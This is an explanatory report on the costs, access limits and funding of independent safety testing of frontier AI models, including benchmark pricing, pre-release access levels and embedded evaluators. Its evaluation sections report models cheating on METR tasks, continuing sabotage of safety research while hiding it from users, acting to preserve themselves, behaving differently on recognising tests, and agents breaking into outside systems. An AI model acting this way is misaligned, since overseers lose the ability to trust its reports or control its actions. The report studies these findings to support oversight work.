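| PaperBench | Replicates 20 machine-learning papers | about $9,500 | $76,000 |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 data-science competitions | about $5,500 | $44,000 |
| The Well | Trains a new model design on 16 scientific datasets | about $2,400 | $19,200 |

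GAIA needs no training, so its cost depends almost entirely on the model and scaffold. MLE-Bench gives the agent 24 hours on one chip for each competition. At $1.50 an hour for an A10, a smaller and older chip than the H100, that comes to

75 × 24 × $1.50 = $2,700

before the agent has used a single token. Tokens for OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, roughly doubled the bill. A newer model might do the same work with far cheaper tokens, but even free ones would leave the $2,700.

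The Well tests small models that simulate things like fluids and exploding stars, not chatbots. The tester trains each design with five different settings on each of 16 datasets, and each run takes 12 hours on one H100, so one evaluation takes 80 training runs and 960 chip-hours. A chip shortage therefore directly raises the tester's costs. At the one-year H100 contract rates that SemiAnalysis recorded, the cost of an evaluation would have risen from about $1,630 in October 2025 to $2,260 in March 2026.

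A tester can't stop the training early, because the test measures how good the trained model is. OpenAI made a cheaper version of PaperBench by leaving out the step that runs the agent's code. This halves the cost of the agent's work and cuts grading from $66 to $10 per paper, but it no longer tests whether the code reproduces the paper's results, which was the point of the full test.

### Expensive runs are often no more accurate

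The most expensive run beat all the cheaper ones on only one of HAL's nine benchmarks. On a set of scientific programming problems, o3 and o4-mini both solved 9.2 per cent, but o3 cost $111 and o4-mini cost $1.74. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, GPT-5 with one scaffold scored 42 per cent for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with a different scaffold scored 40 per cent for $1,577.

Extra reasoning didn't reliably help either. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 cases, and in 21 of them the higher setting gave an equal or lower score. They write in the abstract that higher effort *reduced* accuracy in most runs, and the Hugging Face article repeats this, but the 21 cases include ties. With one attempt per task, many of the small differences could also be luck. If extra reasoning had no effect, about half the comparisons would come out equal or worse.

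HAL and AISI varied different things, so this result need not contradict AISI's finding that larger token budgets raise success rates. HAL's high setting for Anthropic's models allowed 4,096 tokens of reasoning, whereas AISI let agents use millions of tokens over a whole attempt. In HAL's data, accuracy also rose with total token use on six of the nine benchmarks. A high price can come from expensive tokens or from an agent repeating the same steps, neither of which improves the answer.

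The scaffold can matter as much as the model. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers, Opus 4.1 scored 51 per cent for $412 with a scaffold written for that benchmark. Opus 4.5 scored 78 per cent for $87 with Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code. According to the website, Opus 4.5 did far worse with the old scaffold. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do therefore has to try several scaffolds and pay to run the benchmark with each one.

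### How to ask fewer questions

A benchmark of fixed questions usually contains far more questions than a tester needs. *Item response theory*, which comes from the design of school and aptitude tests, helps to choose which ones to keep. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ)).

The information the answer gives about θ is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a question the model would get right half the time and 0.0475 for one it would get right 95 per cent of the time. The harder question therefore gives about five times as much information.

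To use this, a tester collects many earlier models' answers to the full benchmark and estimates each question's difficulty. The tester then keeps a small set of questions that best represents the rest. A new model answers only those, and the tester uses its answers to estimate its ability and predict how it would have done on the others. tinyBenchmarks used this approach to cut MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 per cent, according to the Hugging Face article. A random sample of 100 questions would typically be off by up to five percentage points.

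HELM, Stanford's large set of tests for language models, cost roughly $100,000 in fees and chip time to run on 30 models in 2022. Flash-HELM reduces the cost by giving every model a short test and only the models near the top a detailed one. If 30 models each answer 100 questions and the best five each answer another 1,000, the tester pays for 8,000 answers, compared with 300,000 if all 30 models answered 10,000 questions each. Models further down the list are ranked less precisely as a result.

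Agents need a different method. Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier agents have solved, because a task that every agent passes or every agent fails does little to show which agents are better. This removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks on seven benchmarks, which would cut the cost of testing by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3 if all tasks cost the same. The Hugging Face article rounds this up to between 2 and 3.5. On Ndzomga's figures, the $320,000 would fall to between $96,000 and $179,000.

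The shorter tests ranked agents in nearly the same order as the full ones, with an average correlation of 0.94. They were much worse at predicting an agent's actual score, especially when the agent used a scaffold that the earlier agents hadn't used. The method also needs five to ten agents to take the full benchmark first, and it fails when there are too few tasks of middling difficulty. SciCode, the scientific programming benchmark, had only four such tasks out of 65.

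This filter has a more serious problem for safety testers, because it removes the tasks that almost no agent has solved, and a government would want to know if a new model solved one of them. Ndzomga accepts that the method doesn't suit claims about a model's absolute abilities and recommends a full test after a big jump in ability, but a tester can't always know that a jump has happened without running the full test.

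The 100- to 200-fold saving on fixed questions therefore shrinks to 3.5-fold at best for agents, and to almost nothing for tests that involve training models. Fixed-question tests have thousands of questions, many of which measure the same thing. An agent benchmark may have only 50 tasks, each long and unpredictable, and old results predict new ones poorly when someone changes the scaffold. Running fewer tasks also doesn't shorten the ones that remain, so when a single task is a 12-hour training run, a tester can save only by measuring less.

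Testers can also avoid paying for the same result twice. HAL publishes the complete logs of its agents' attempts, so other researchers can study how agents failed without rerunning them. The logs are encrypted to keep the answers out of future models' training data. According to the Hugging Face article, using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods of shortening tests combined. That seems too optimistic, because using results twice would halve the bill, and Ndzomga's filter alone saves about that much. New models would also still need testing, because existing logs don't cover them.

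Even for an older model, logs under the same name may come from different versions. The hosting company Together AI replaced one version of DeepSeek R1 with a newer one without changing the name, so tests from before and after the change aren't comparable.

### Why the bill can rise while prices fall

Testing the best available models has become more expensive even as AI prices have fallen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The estimated fall is near the bottom of Cottier's range of 9- to 900-fold, partly because it is based on the price of whole benchmarks instead of single tokens. Newer models often produce more tokens per question, which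 offsets part of the fall in token prices.

Both can be true because the best score keeps rising. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of token prices falling tenfold while a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference. The new score would then cost ten times as much as the old one did, even though matching the old score would cost only a tenth of what it did before.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a real example of the first kind. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. At that pace, it would fall about fivefold in a year. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate these savings, because small models trained to imitate larger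 ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

The estimates are rough. For software tasks, the margin of error runs from a 32-fold annual fall to a slight rise, and each group of record-setting models has only five to seven members. HAL's website also has counterexamples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the best score on GAIA and cost $178, while the slightly older Opus 4.1 scored lower and cost $562.

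But the savings from passing a fixed benchmark cheaply don't last long. HAL's team has declared CORE-Bench solved, which means the benchmark can no longer distinguish the best agents from each other. Testers who want to follow the frontier need harder tasks, which usually take longer and use more tokens. Cottier guesses that thorough and timely testing of the newest models might cost millions of dollars a year.

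### Experts, exploits and engineers

HAL's $40,000 doesn't include salaries. Its website lists more than 30 authors, and paying each of them for a month would have cost more than that at almost any wage. Before the team built shared software, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week. A bug in a program that recorded the agents' costs took months to fix, even with help from the program's maker.

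People also have to check that the test works. The team spent about $1,000 running one customer-service agent before an automated search of the logs found that the agent's instructions contained questions from the test. On CORE-Bench, the automatic grader passed Opus 4.5 on 35 of 45 papers, and checking by hand raised the total to 43. Repeating the test eight times would have made the score more precise but would not have corrected the grading errors.

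Comparing agents with humans is also expensive. RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research, has seven tasks of up to eight hours each. Running one agent on all seven costs $140 to $840 in chip time, according to the Hugging Face article's figures. METR also collected 71 attempts by human experts for comparison. If each attempt took the full eight hours and the experts charged $100 an hour, their time would cost $56,800.

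The cost rises with the length of the task. METR has only a few very long tasks for measuring time horizons. At the same hourly rate, paying three people to do a 40-hour task would cost $12,000, even if some of them failed, and cheaper computing wouldn't reduce that cost.

The unpublished software flaws that Chris Canal wants for a harder hacking test may be the most expensive item. At $50,000 to $100,000 each, four to six of them would cost about as much as the eightfold version of HAL. Canal told Axios that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A flaw may also be usable for only one round of testing, because a closed model that finds it leaves a record on the developer's computers. One AI company dismissed his concern and suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. Testers wouldn't have to buy flaws that way, but an outside tester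 would need some other way to be sure that the model wasn't attacking real systems.

### Who could pay $320,000

For a university group, $320,000 is a large grant. HAL had several funders and still skipped Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because the tests would have cost about $20,000. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $320,000 every three and a half minutes. MiniMax, the much smaller Chinese developer, would take about 20 hours to spend $320,000 on research compute. Even $5 million a year, a generous reading of Cottier's guess, is less than OpenAI planned to spend on compute in an hour.

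So the main obstacle to repeating HAL's tests eight times is finding someone to pay, at least for models already on sale. Developers already cover part of the cost. OpenAI gave HAL API credits for the original study, and the website now thanks Google as well. Foundations and Princeton provided the rest of the funding. Nothing in HAL's results suggests that the credits led to favourable treatment. One GAIA run using OpenAI's o3 cost $2,828 and scored 28.5 per cent, among the worst results for the money on the leaderboard.

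Credits can still influence which models get tested. HAL left Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web, and its acknowledgments don't list Anthropic, the model's developer, among the companies that provided credits. Opus 4.1 was also the most expensive model in the study, so the omission may have had nothing to do with donations. But if some companies pay for tests of their own models and others don't, a leaderboard's coverage can be uneven even when every score is accurate.

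The larger risk is that testers will soften their criticism to protect their next grant. Lawrence Chan told Axios that testers who need access from companies "have to stay on their good side." Testers who also rely on the developer for free credits have a second reason to be careful, even if no one threatens them. If a research group has planned two years of work around those credits, losing them could disrupt all of it.

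Credits that a developer promises in advance, for tests it doesn't choose and results it can't veto, protect a tester's independence better than credits it renews after reading each report. A common fund would protect it better still. Five developers could each contribute $64,000 of the $320,000, and a separate body could distribute the money, so that no single company could punish a tester by withdrawing. Foundations or governments could also cover the whole amount, which is small enough that they wouldn't need many donors. Funding alone still wouldn't give testers access to the next model before its release.

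## Testing before release: short windows, rate limits and partial access

Before a model is released, its developer decides who may test it, which version they get, how long they have and how many tokens they may use. Outside groups can't buy more access, so even a well-funded one can run short of time or tokens. The published accounts of two such tests, of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, give a fairly good idea of what outsiders had to work with.

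### A week with Claude Sonnet 4.5

AISI got access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic released the model in the week of 29 September, together with its *system card*, the technical report a developer publishes on a new model. Anthropic writes in the card that AISI and Apollo Research sent summaries of their first findings "on fairly short notice". Charnock and colleagues surveyed published evaluation reports for their January 2026 paper on access. They give the testers' time as less than a week in one passage and one week in another.

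Both groups mainly studied how the model tends to behave. AISI tested it in invented scenarios where it learned that it would be replaced. It acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. Apollo recorded no strategic deception, compared with rates of up to 12 per cent for other models. Both groups called their findings preliminary, and AISI had only begun to check whether details of its scenarios explained the result.

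Apollo could read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Neither summary mentions access to the model's internals, and the card's section on outside testing gives no token allowance or rate limit. Anthropic describes the version it shared as a late snapshot, although both summaries call it an early one. Anthropic found no significant differences between that snapshot and the released model in anything it or the testers had studied.

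Because it had so little time, AISI built its tests partly on a scenario and a software tool from Anthropic. That was sensible, but an outside test that uses the company's materials is more likely to miss the same problems the company misses. Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts per model from its own collection of such scenarios. Its staff could also examine the model's internals for reactions that did not appear in its output.

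### GPT-5.6 Sol: more access, and an unusable score

For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reports having access to the final version, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied instructions for its own scaffold and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR doesn't state any dates, token budget or rate limit in its report, or complain about them.

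Its main difficulty was that the model cheated. METR uses the word for attempts that exploit a bug in the test or break a task's rules, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model's 50 per cent time horizon therefore depended on how METR counted those attempts:

- as failures: about 11.3 hours (95 per cent interval 5 to 40)
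- left out: 71 hours (13 to 11,400)
- as successes: more than 270 hours

METR considers none of the three results robust. More runs might have produced some honest attempts at the long tasks, which had no data once the cheating attempts were excluded. But METR still wouldn't have known which way of counting the cheating attempts was right.

METR still judged that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so it relied more on information from the developer than on its own measurement.

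AISI tested the same model and could read its full reasoning, according to OpenAI's system card. When AISI placed the model in the middle of sabotaging safety research, the model continued the sabotage in about 1 per cent of cases. In 76 per cent of those, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but didn't disclose it in its messages to the user, so a tester who saw only the messages would have seen no admission. AISI couldn't read the full reasoning of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, so it couldn't firmly say whether the new model was better or worse.

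### One endpoint for several testers

By July 2026, some testers had told Axios that they had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Researchers also often shared a single API endpoint (the address their software sends requests to) and a single rate limit, so they soon reached the limit and couldn't run large tests in the time they had. Axios doesn't name these testers or give any limits, so it's hard to know how common the problem is. The dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at least support the complaint about having only days.

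AISI's hacking suite shows how a shared quota could matter. It has 107 tasks with five runs each, and a run may use up to 50 million tokens. Assume, purely for illustration, that the endpoint accepts 4 million tokens a minute and that four groups share it equally. If every run uses its whole budget, one group needs

107 × 5 × 50 million = 26.75 billion tokens

26.75 billion ÷ 1 million per minute = 26,750 minutes, or 18.6 days.

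The group would finish in 4.6 days with the endpoint to itself. If it had to share the endpoint and had only five days, it could try each task once but not five times.

Many runs end early, which shortens testing. AISI's average run cost about a sixth as much as its most expensive one, and if token use follows the same ratio, testing through the shared endpoint would take 3.1 days. Testing a second version of the model, one without refusals, would bring the total to 6.2 days, and a bug that forced the group to start again would add more. A group that shortens its runs to save tokens first loses the ability to test the longest attacks, such as AISI's 32-step attack on a company network.

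The full 26.75 billion tokens would cost $32,100 at AISI's highest price. Paying more wouldn't shorten the wait, because the cap is on tokens. Only the developer can shorten it, for example by raising the limit, giving each group its own endpoint or leaving cached text out of the count.

The group would need 3.7 million tokens a minute to finish the full suite in five days. The earlier estimate was that an eight-chip server takes six or seven minutes to produce a million output tokens, so this would require about 200 chips, and probably fewer because an agent's tokens are mostly input. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. A developer might be short of chips in general and still have enough for this, so a cap as tight as the one in the example would mostly reflect the developer's priorities.

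### What each depth of access can find

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to test it. They combine these into three access levels, each including everything in the level before.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Outputs, chain of thought, versions without refusals, safety filters on or off | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
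| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling settings, responses of the safety filters | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings used in deployment | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning with the tester's own training objective | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

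*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model a little further on new data. *Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally as it runs, and *gradients* show how small changes inside the model would alter the result.

At AL1, testers can find obvious weaknesses. Testing a version that doesn't refuse requests gives them some idea of the worst the model could do, and reading the chain of thought helps them tell whether the model failed at a dangerous task or declined to try. But they can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and black-box methods have been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only particular inputs trigger.

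AL2 can save a great deal of sampling. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 tries. A black-box tester would need about 3,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

A tester who can see the probability of each possible next word could find an unlikely one with a single request. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer who can give testers little time could partly make up for it by giving them deeper access. Seeing these probabilities helps less with agents, because the number of paths an agent might take grows with every step. Testers can also fine-tune the model to see what a determined user could get out of it by training away its refusals.

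AL3 lets testers look for things that never appear in a model's output. On open models, white-box methods have proved the most useful for uncovering harmful behaviour and *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model. thezvi reports that OpenAI has since agreed to host researchers from Goodfire, which specialises in models' internals, to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

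Each higher level of access brings the developer more risk and more work. Someone who analyses enough token probabilities can work out details of a model's size and architecture, and a skilled attacker with access to activations and gradients might recover some of the parameters. The developer's staff also have to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions.

One kind of access can't fully replace another. Even with complete documentation, a black-box tester could easily miss a well-hidden backdoor, and a tester with only five days can make little use of extensive documentation on the training data. The access levels also need work. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but puts the raw chain of thought in AL2, so METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol would count partly as AL2 on that list and as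 AL1 on the other.

### Twenty business days

The 20 business days in the table come from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that model developers can sign. Charnock and colleagues, citing Appendix 3.4 of the Code, sometimes describe 20 days as "appropriate" for most risks and testing methods and sometimes write that the Code requires it. If 20 days is only usually appropriate, a developer could argue that a particular test is an exception.

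Either way, Claude Sonnet 4.5's testers had about a quarter of the 20 business days. A test of that length starting on 22 September would have ended on 17 October. To give the testers that long and still release the model in the last days of September, Anthropic would have had to share it about three weeks earlier.

According to Charnock and colleagues, testers who have one to three weeks are mostly limited to methods they already have. They usually can't design a new test, build a scaffold that suits the model or repeat runs that failed. With a month, they can do these things, and the group in the rate-limit example could finish its 18.6 days of runs.

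A month is also a long time for a developer whose rivals may release something first. Its staff have to support the testers throughout, and it may keep improving the model, so the testers could report on a different version from the one it releases. Freezing the model would prevent this, but the developer would lose a month of improvements. Starting the tests earlier solves this problem, which better security doesn't, but it means testing a less finished model.

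### The developers' reasons, and some answers

Developers have good reasons to be careful about security. A dishonest evaluator, or someone who stole an honest evaluator's password, could use a model version that never refuses requests to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work with several companies might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that companies discussed having their own employees watch outside evaluators, and stopping anyone stationed at one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule would make the few available specialists even harder to find.

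Charnock and colleagues think a leak is unlikely and that developers could offer AL2 today. An API can give testers some of the grey-box and white-box tools while keeping the parameters on the developer's machines. Accounts can expire automatically, logs can record who opened which file, and testers can read the most sensitive documents on the premises. A single contact person would save staff time. Much of this is routine in other industries. The case for offering AL3 now is weaker because the software that would let testers study a model without exposing its secrets is still inefficient for very large computations.

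Hurel and colleagues have tried to turn such safeguards into a shared procedure for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They held three workshops and consulted 39 experts in all, including some from the developers. They list seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, getting round its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after the test. They rate each risk for each type of access and assign countermeasures to the developer, the evaluator or both. A tester who only sends questions could then work under lighter controls than one who reads the parameters.

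Google supported the project, and the paper doesn't try to define how much access is sufficient. Its framework could still make refusals easier to judge, because a developer that cites security would have to name the risk and explain why the listed countermeasure isn't enough.

A developer's terms of use may forbid the kind of probing that a safety test involves, so testers could lose their accounts or be sued. A *legal safe harbour* is a developer's promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed this in a 2024 paper that Hurel and colleagues cite. It would mostly help people who study models already on sale, because it doesn't give testers access to models they can't already use.

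### Depending on goodwill

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was only for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions because of the review. The published report describes a model that cheated and concealed misbehaviour, so the review evidently didn't keep out unwelcome findings. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

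A right like that can influence testers even if the company never uses it. METR will need OpenAI's permission again to test the next model, and OpenAI could decline or invite another tester. Outsiders see only published reports, so they can't tell how often testers have softened their wording or lost access after refusing to.

The developer also writes its own account of the test. In its system card, OpenAI suggests that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training meant to make the model more persistent. That may be right, but readers can compare it with METR's account only because METR published one. The groups that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 hadn't had time to publish theirs when Anthropic's system card came out, so their findings first appeared as short summaries in it.

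### When the model recognises a test

More tokens reduce random error, but they don't help if a model behaves differently because it has recognised the test. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5 per cent of real situations but never when it recognises a test, which it does 58 per cent of the time. Testers would measure a rate of 5 × 0.42 = 2.1 per cent, and even a million runs would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 5 per cent.

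Apollo found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning referred unambiguously to being in a test 58 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Opus 4.1. Apollo couldn't rule out that this partly explained Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception. In AISI's scenarios, references to a test appeared in 16.6 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

It isn't clear that the newer model was better at spotting tests. When AISI asked it to distinguish tests from real use, it did about as well as earlier models, so it may just have mentioned its suspicions more often. GPT-5.6 Sol referred to being in an alignment test in 16 per cent of Apollo's samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Either it noticed tests less often or its awareness had become harder to detect. In one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose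 in about 70 per cent of samples.

Anthropic called its own results an urgent sign that its tests needed to be more realistic. Better scenarios would help, but writing convincing ones takes skilled people and time. Testers with white-box access, which requires the developer's permission, could also search a model's internals for awareness that it doesn't express.

More compute would, in principle, help testers catch very rare behaviour. Anthropic gives the example of a model that inserts a security flaw into its code once in a million requests. A test with 52,000 prompts would have about a 5 per cent chance of catching it. For a 95 per cent chance, a tester would need about 3 million attempts, which would cost $5.5 million at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per attempt. Someone would also have to recognise the flaw among 3 million pieces of code.

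Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues that testing a model just before release is too late, because it can do harm during training or internal tests. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing in July 2026. A longer testing window just before release would not have prevented the break-in.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with much the same access as employees. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These *embedded evaluators* could follow a model during training and wouldn't have to fit their work into the last week before release.

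The talks soon turned to who would control publication. Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have changed in at least some of the talks. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

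Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't seem to meet.

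The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is more independent. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier, with six researchers who work much as employees do. Anthropic can't veto their reports, and can demand redactions only of customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR's contract with OpenAI four months earlier had no such protection.

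Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." The AI agents at work at Anthropic outnumbered the six by about 5,000 to one. Krell's objection concerns what such a team doesn't have time to examine, but a small team can still find problems. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities, in work published in March 2026.

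OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, another evaluator. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, more than four times as long as the Code's 20 business days. They will check, among other things, whether training rewarded the model for working against its developers and whether monitoring would catch the model doing so. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

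Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule depends on employees being willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, their former colleagues may now be more reluctant to speak to Apollo.

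The terms for outside testers are vague about compute. OpenAI's promise to supply computing power for Apollo's tests, as quoted by thezvi, sets no amount and doesn't specify who decides what Apollo needs. At Anthropic, METR gets internal tools comparable to those of the company's own risk teams, according to Infobae. If that includes computing power, METR would probably get about as much as those teams. But even employees can be refused compute, as OpenAI's Superalignment researchers were when senior managers routinely turned down their requests for extra chips.

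## Claude Mythos Preview: who gets a model that is not on general sale

After testing, developers normally sell a new model to anyone who can pay for it. In April 2026 Anthropic instead limited Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, to about fifty organisations it had chosen. Over the following months Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government tried several other ways of deciding who could use the strongest models.

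### The first fifty organisations

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, though Fortune (2026) put the number at roughly 40. Anthropic later gave a total of roughly 50, including the named partners.

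Anthropic gave access to organisations whose software much of the world depends on. It said Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted the flaws fixed first.

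Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits, about $2 million per organisation if shared equally. After that it would charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At the input price, $2 million buys 80 billion tokens. Anthropic wasn't selling access to the doctoral student, but her $2,000 would have bought 80 million input tokens, not quite enough for two of AISI's longest test runs before any caching discount.

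Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. The money can pay people to check, report and fix flaws, which Anthropic described in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) as the new bottleneck because models could now find so many.

The announcement included no way for ordinary customers, universities or small security companies to get access, though open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. Researchers could study the model only if Anthropic invited them to test it. In June Anthropic listed safety testers among the groups it would prioritise in later rounds.

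### Security and serving costs

Anthropic cited security as its reason for not putting the model on general sale. It said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous output, and it planned to test them on a less risky model.

But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to wait. In late March, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft announcement that described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release. In the drafts quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was trying to make it much more efficient before selling it widely.

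The fifty organisations probably needed very little of Anthropic's capacity. Suppose they used all $100 million of credits in six months, and that a chip serving them earned the $2.60 an hour estimated earlier for OpenAI:

$100 million ÷ ($2.60 × 4,380 hours) ≈ 8,800 H100-equivalents.

That is about 0.7 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025. Selling the model to everyone would have been much harder, since Anthropic was already rationing its subscribers' usage. So compute could help explain why the model wasn't on general sale, but it doesn't explain why the first group was only fifty.

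### The White House objects

Anthropic soon wanted to give about 70 more organisations access. In a Bloomberg report of 30 April, carried by The Edge Singapore, an anonymous administration official confirmed that the White House opposed the plan.

The evidence that compute was one of the reasons is weaker. It comes from unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal, who said officials feared that Anthropic couldn't serve more users without slowing the government's use of Mythos. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* summarises the same report and adds that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* attributes the worry about government use to a single source and says officials cited security concerns. By then, Anthropic had admitted it was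 investigating possible unauthorised access to the model.

An Anthropic spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Epoch AI's estimates partly support Sacks's belief, since they put Anthropic third among the five large developers. Still, if the 70 newcomers had each used $2 million of tokens in six months, they would have needed only about 1 per cent of Anthropic's chips. That could matter at busy times on a service that was already unreliable, but Anthropic could have served government users first at those times instead of turning the companies away.

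The administration was advising on who else could use the model while seeking access for its own agencies. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in mid-April that agencies were asking for it, even though the government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Pentagon. The National Security Agency already had access, according to The Decoder.

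On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, more than twice the number in the disputed plan, after what it called close collaboration with partners that included the US government. The organisations came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. The expansion doesn't prove that compute was plentiful in April, because Anthropic had been signing deals for more of it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, so outsiders can't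 check how well the 100-million estimate fits them.

### One model under two names

A week later Anthropic put a model of this class on general sale as Claude Fable 5 and released it to the restricted programme as Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the underlying model is the same, but Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

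The version anyone could buy and the version limited to approved organisations both cost $10 per million input tokens, according to Fortune (2026), so the cost of serving them can't explain the difference in access. By June the remaining restriction was about security. It is less clear why Anthropic had waited since April to sell the model widely. It first added better safeguards and cut the input price by 60 per cent, and it might have been waiting for either change.

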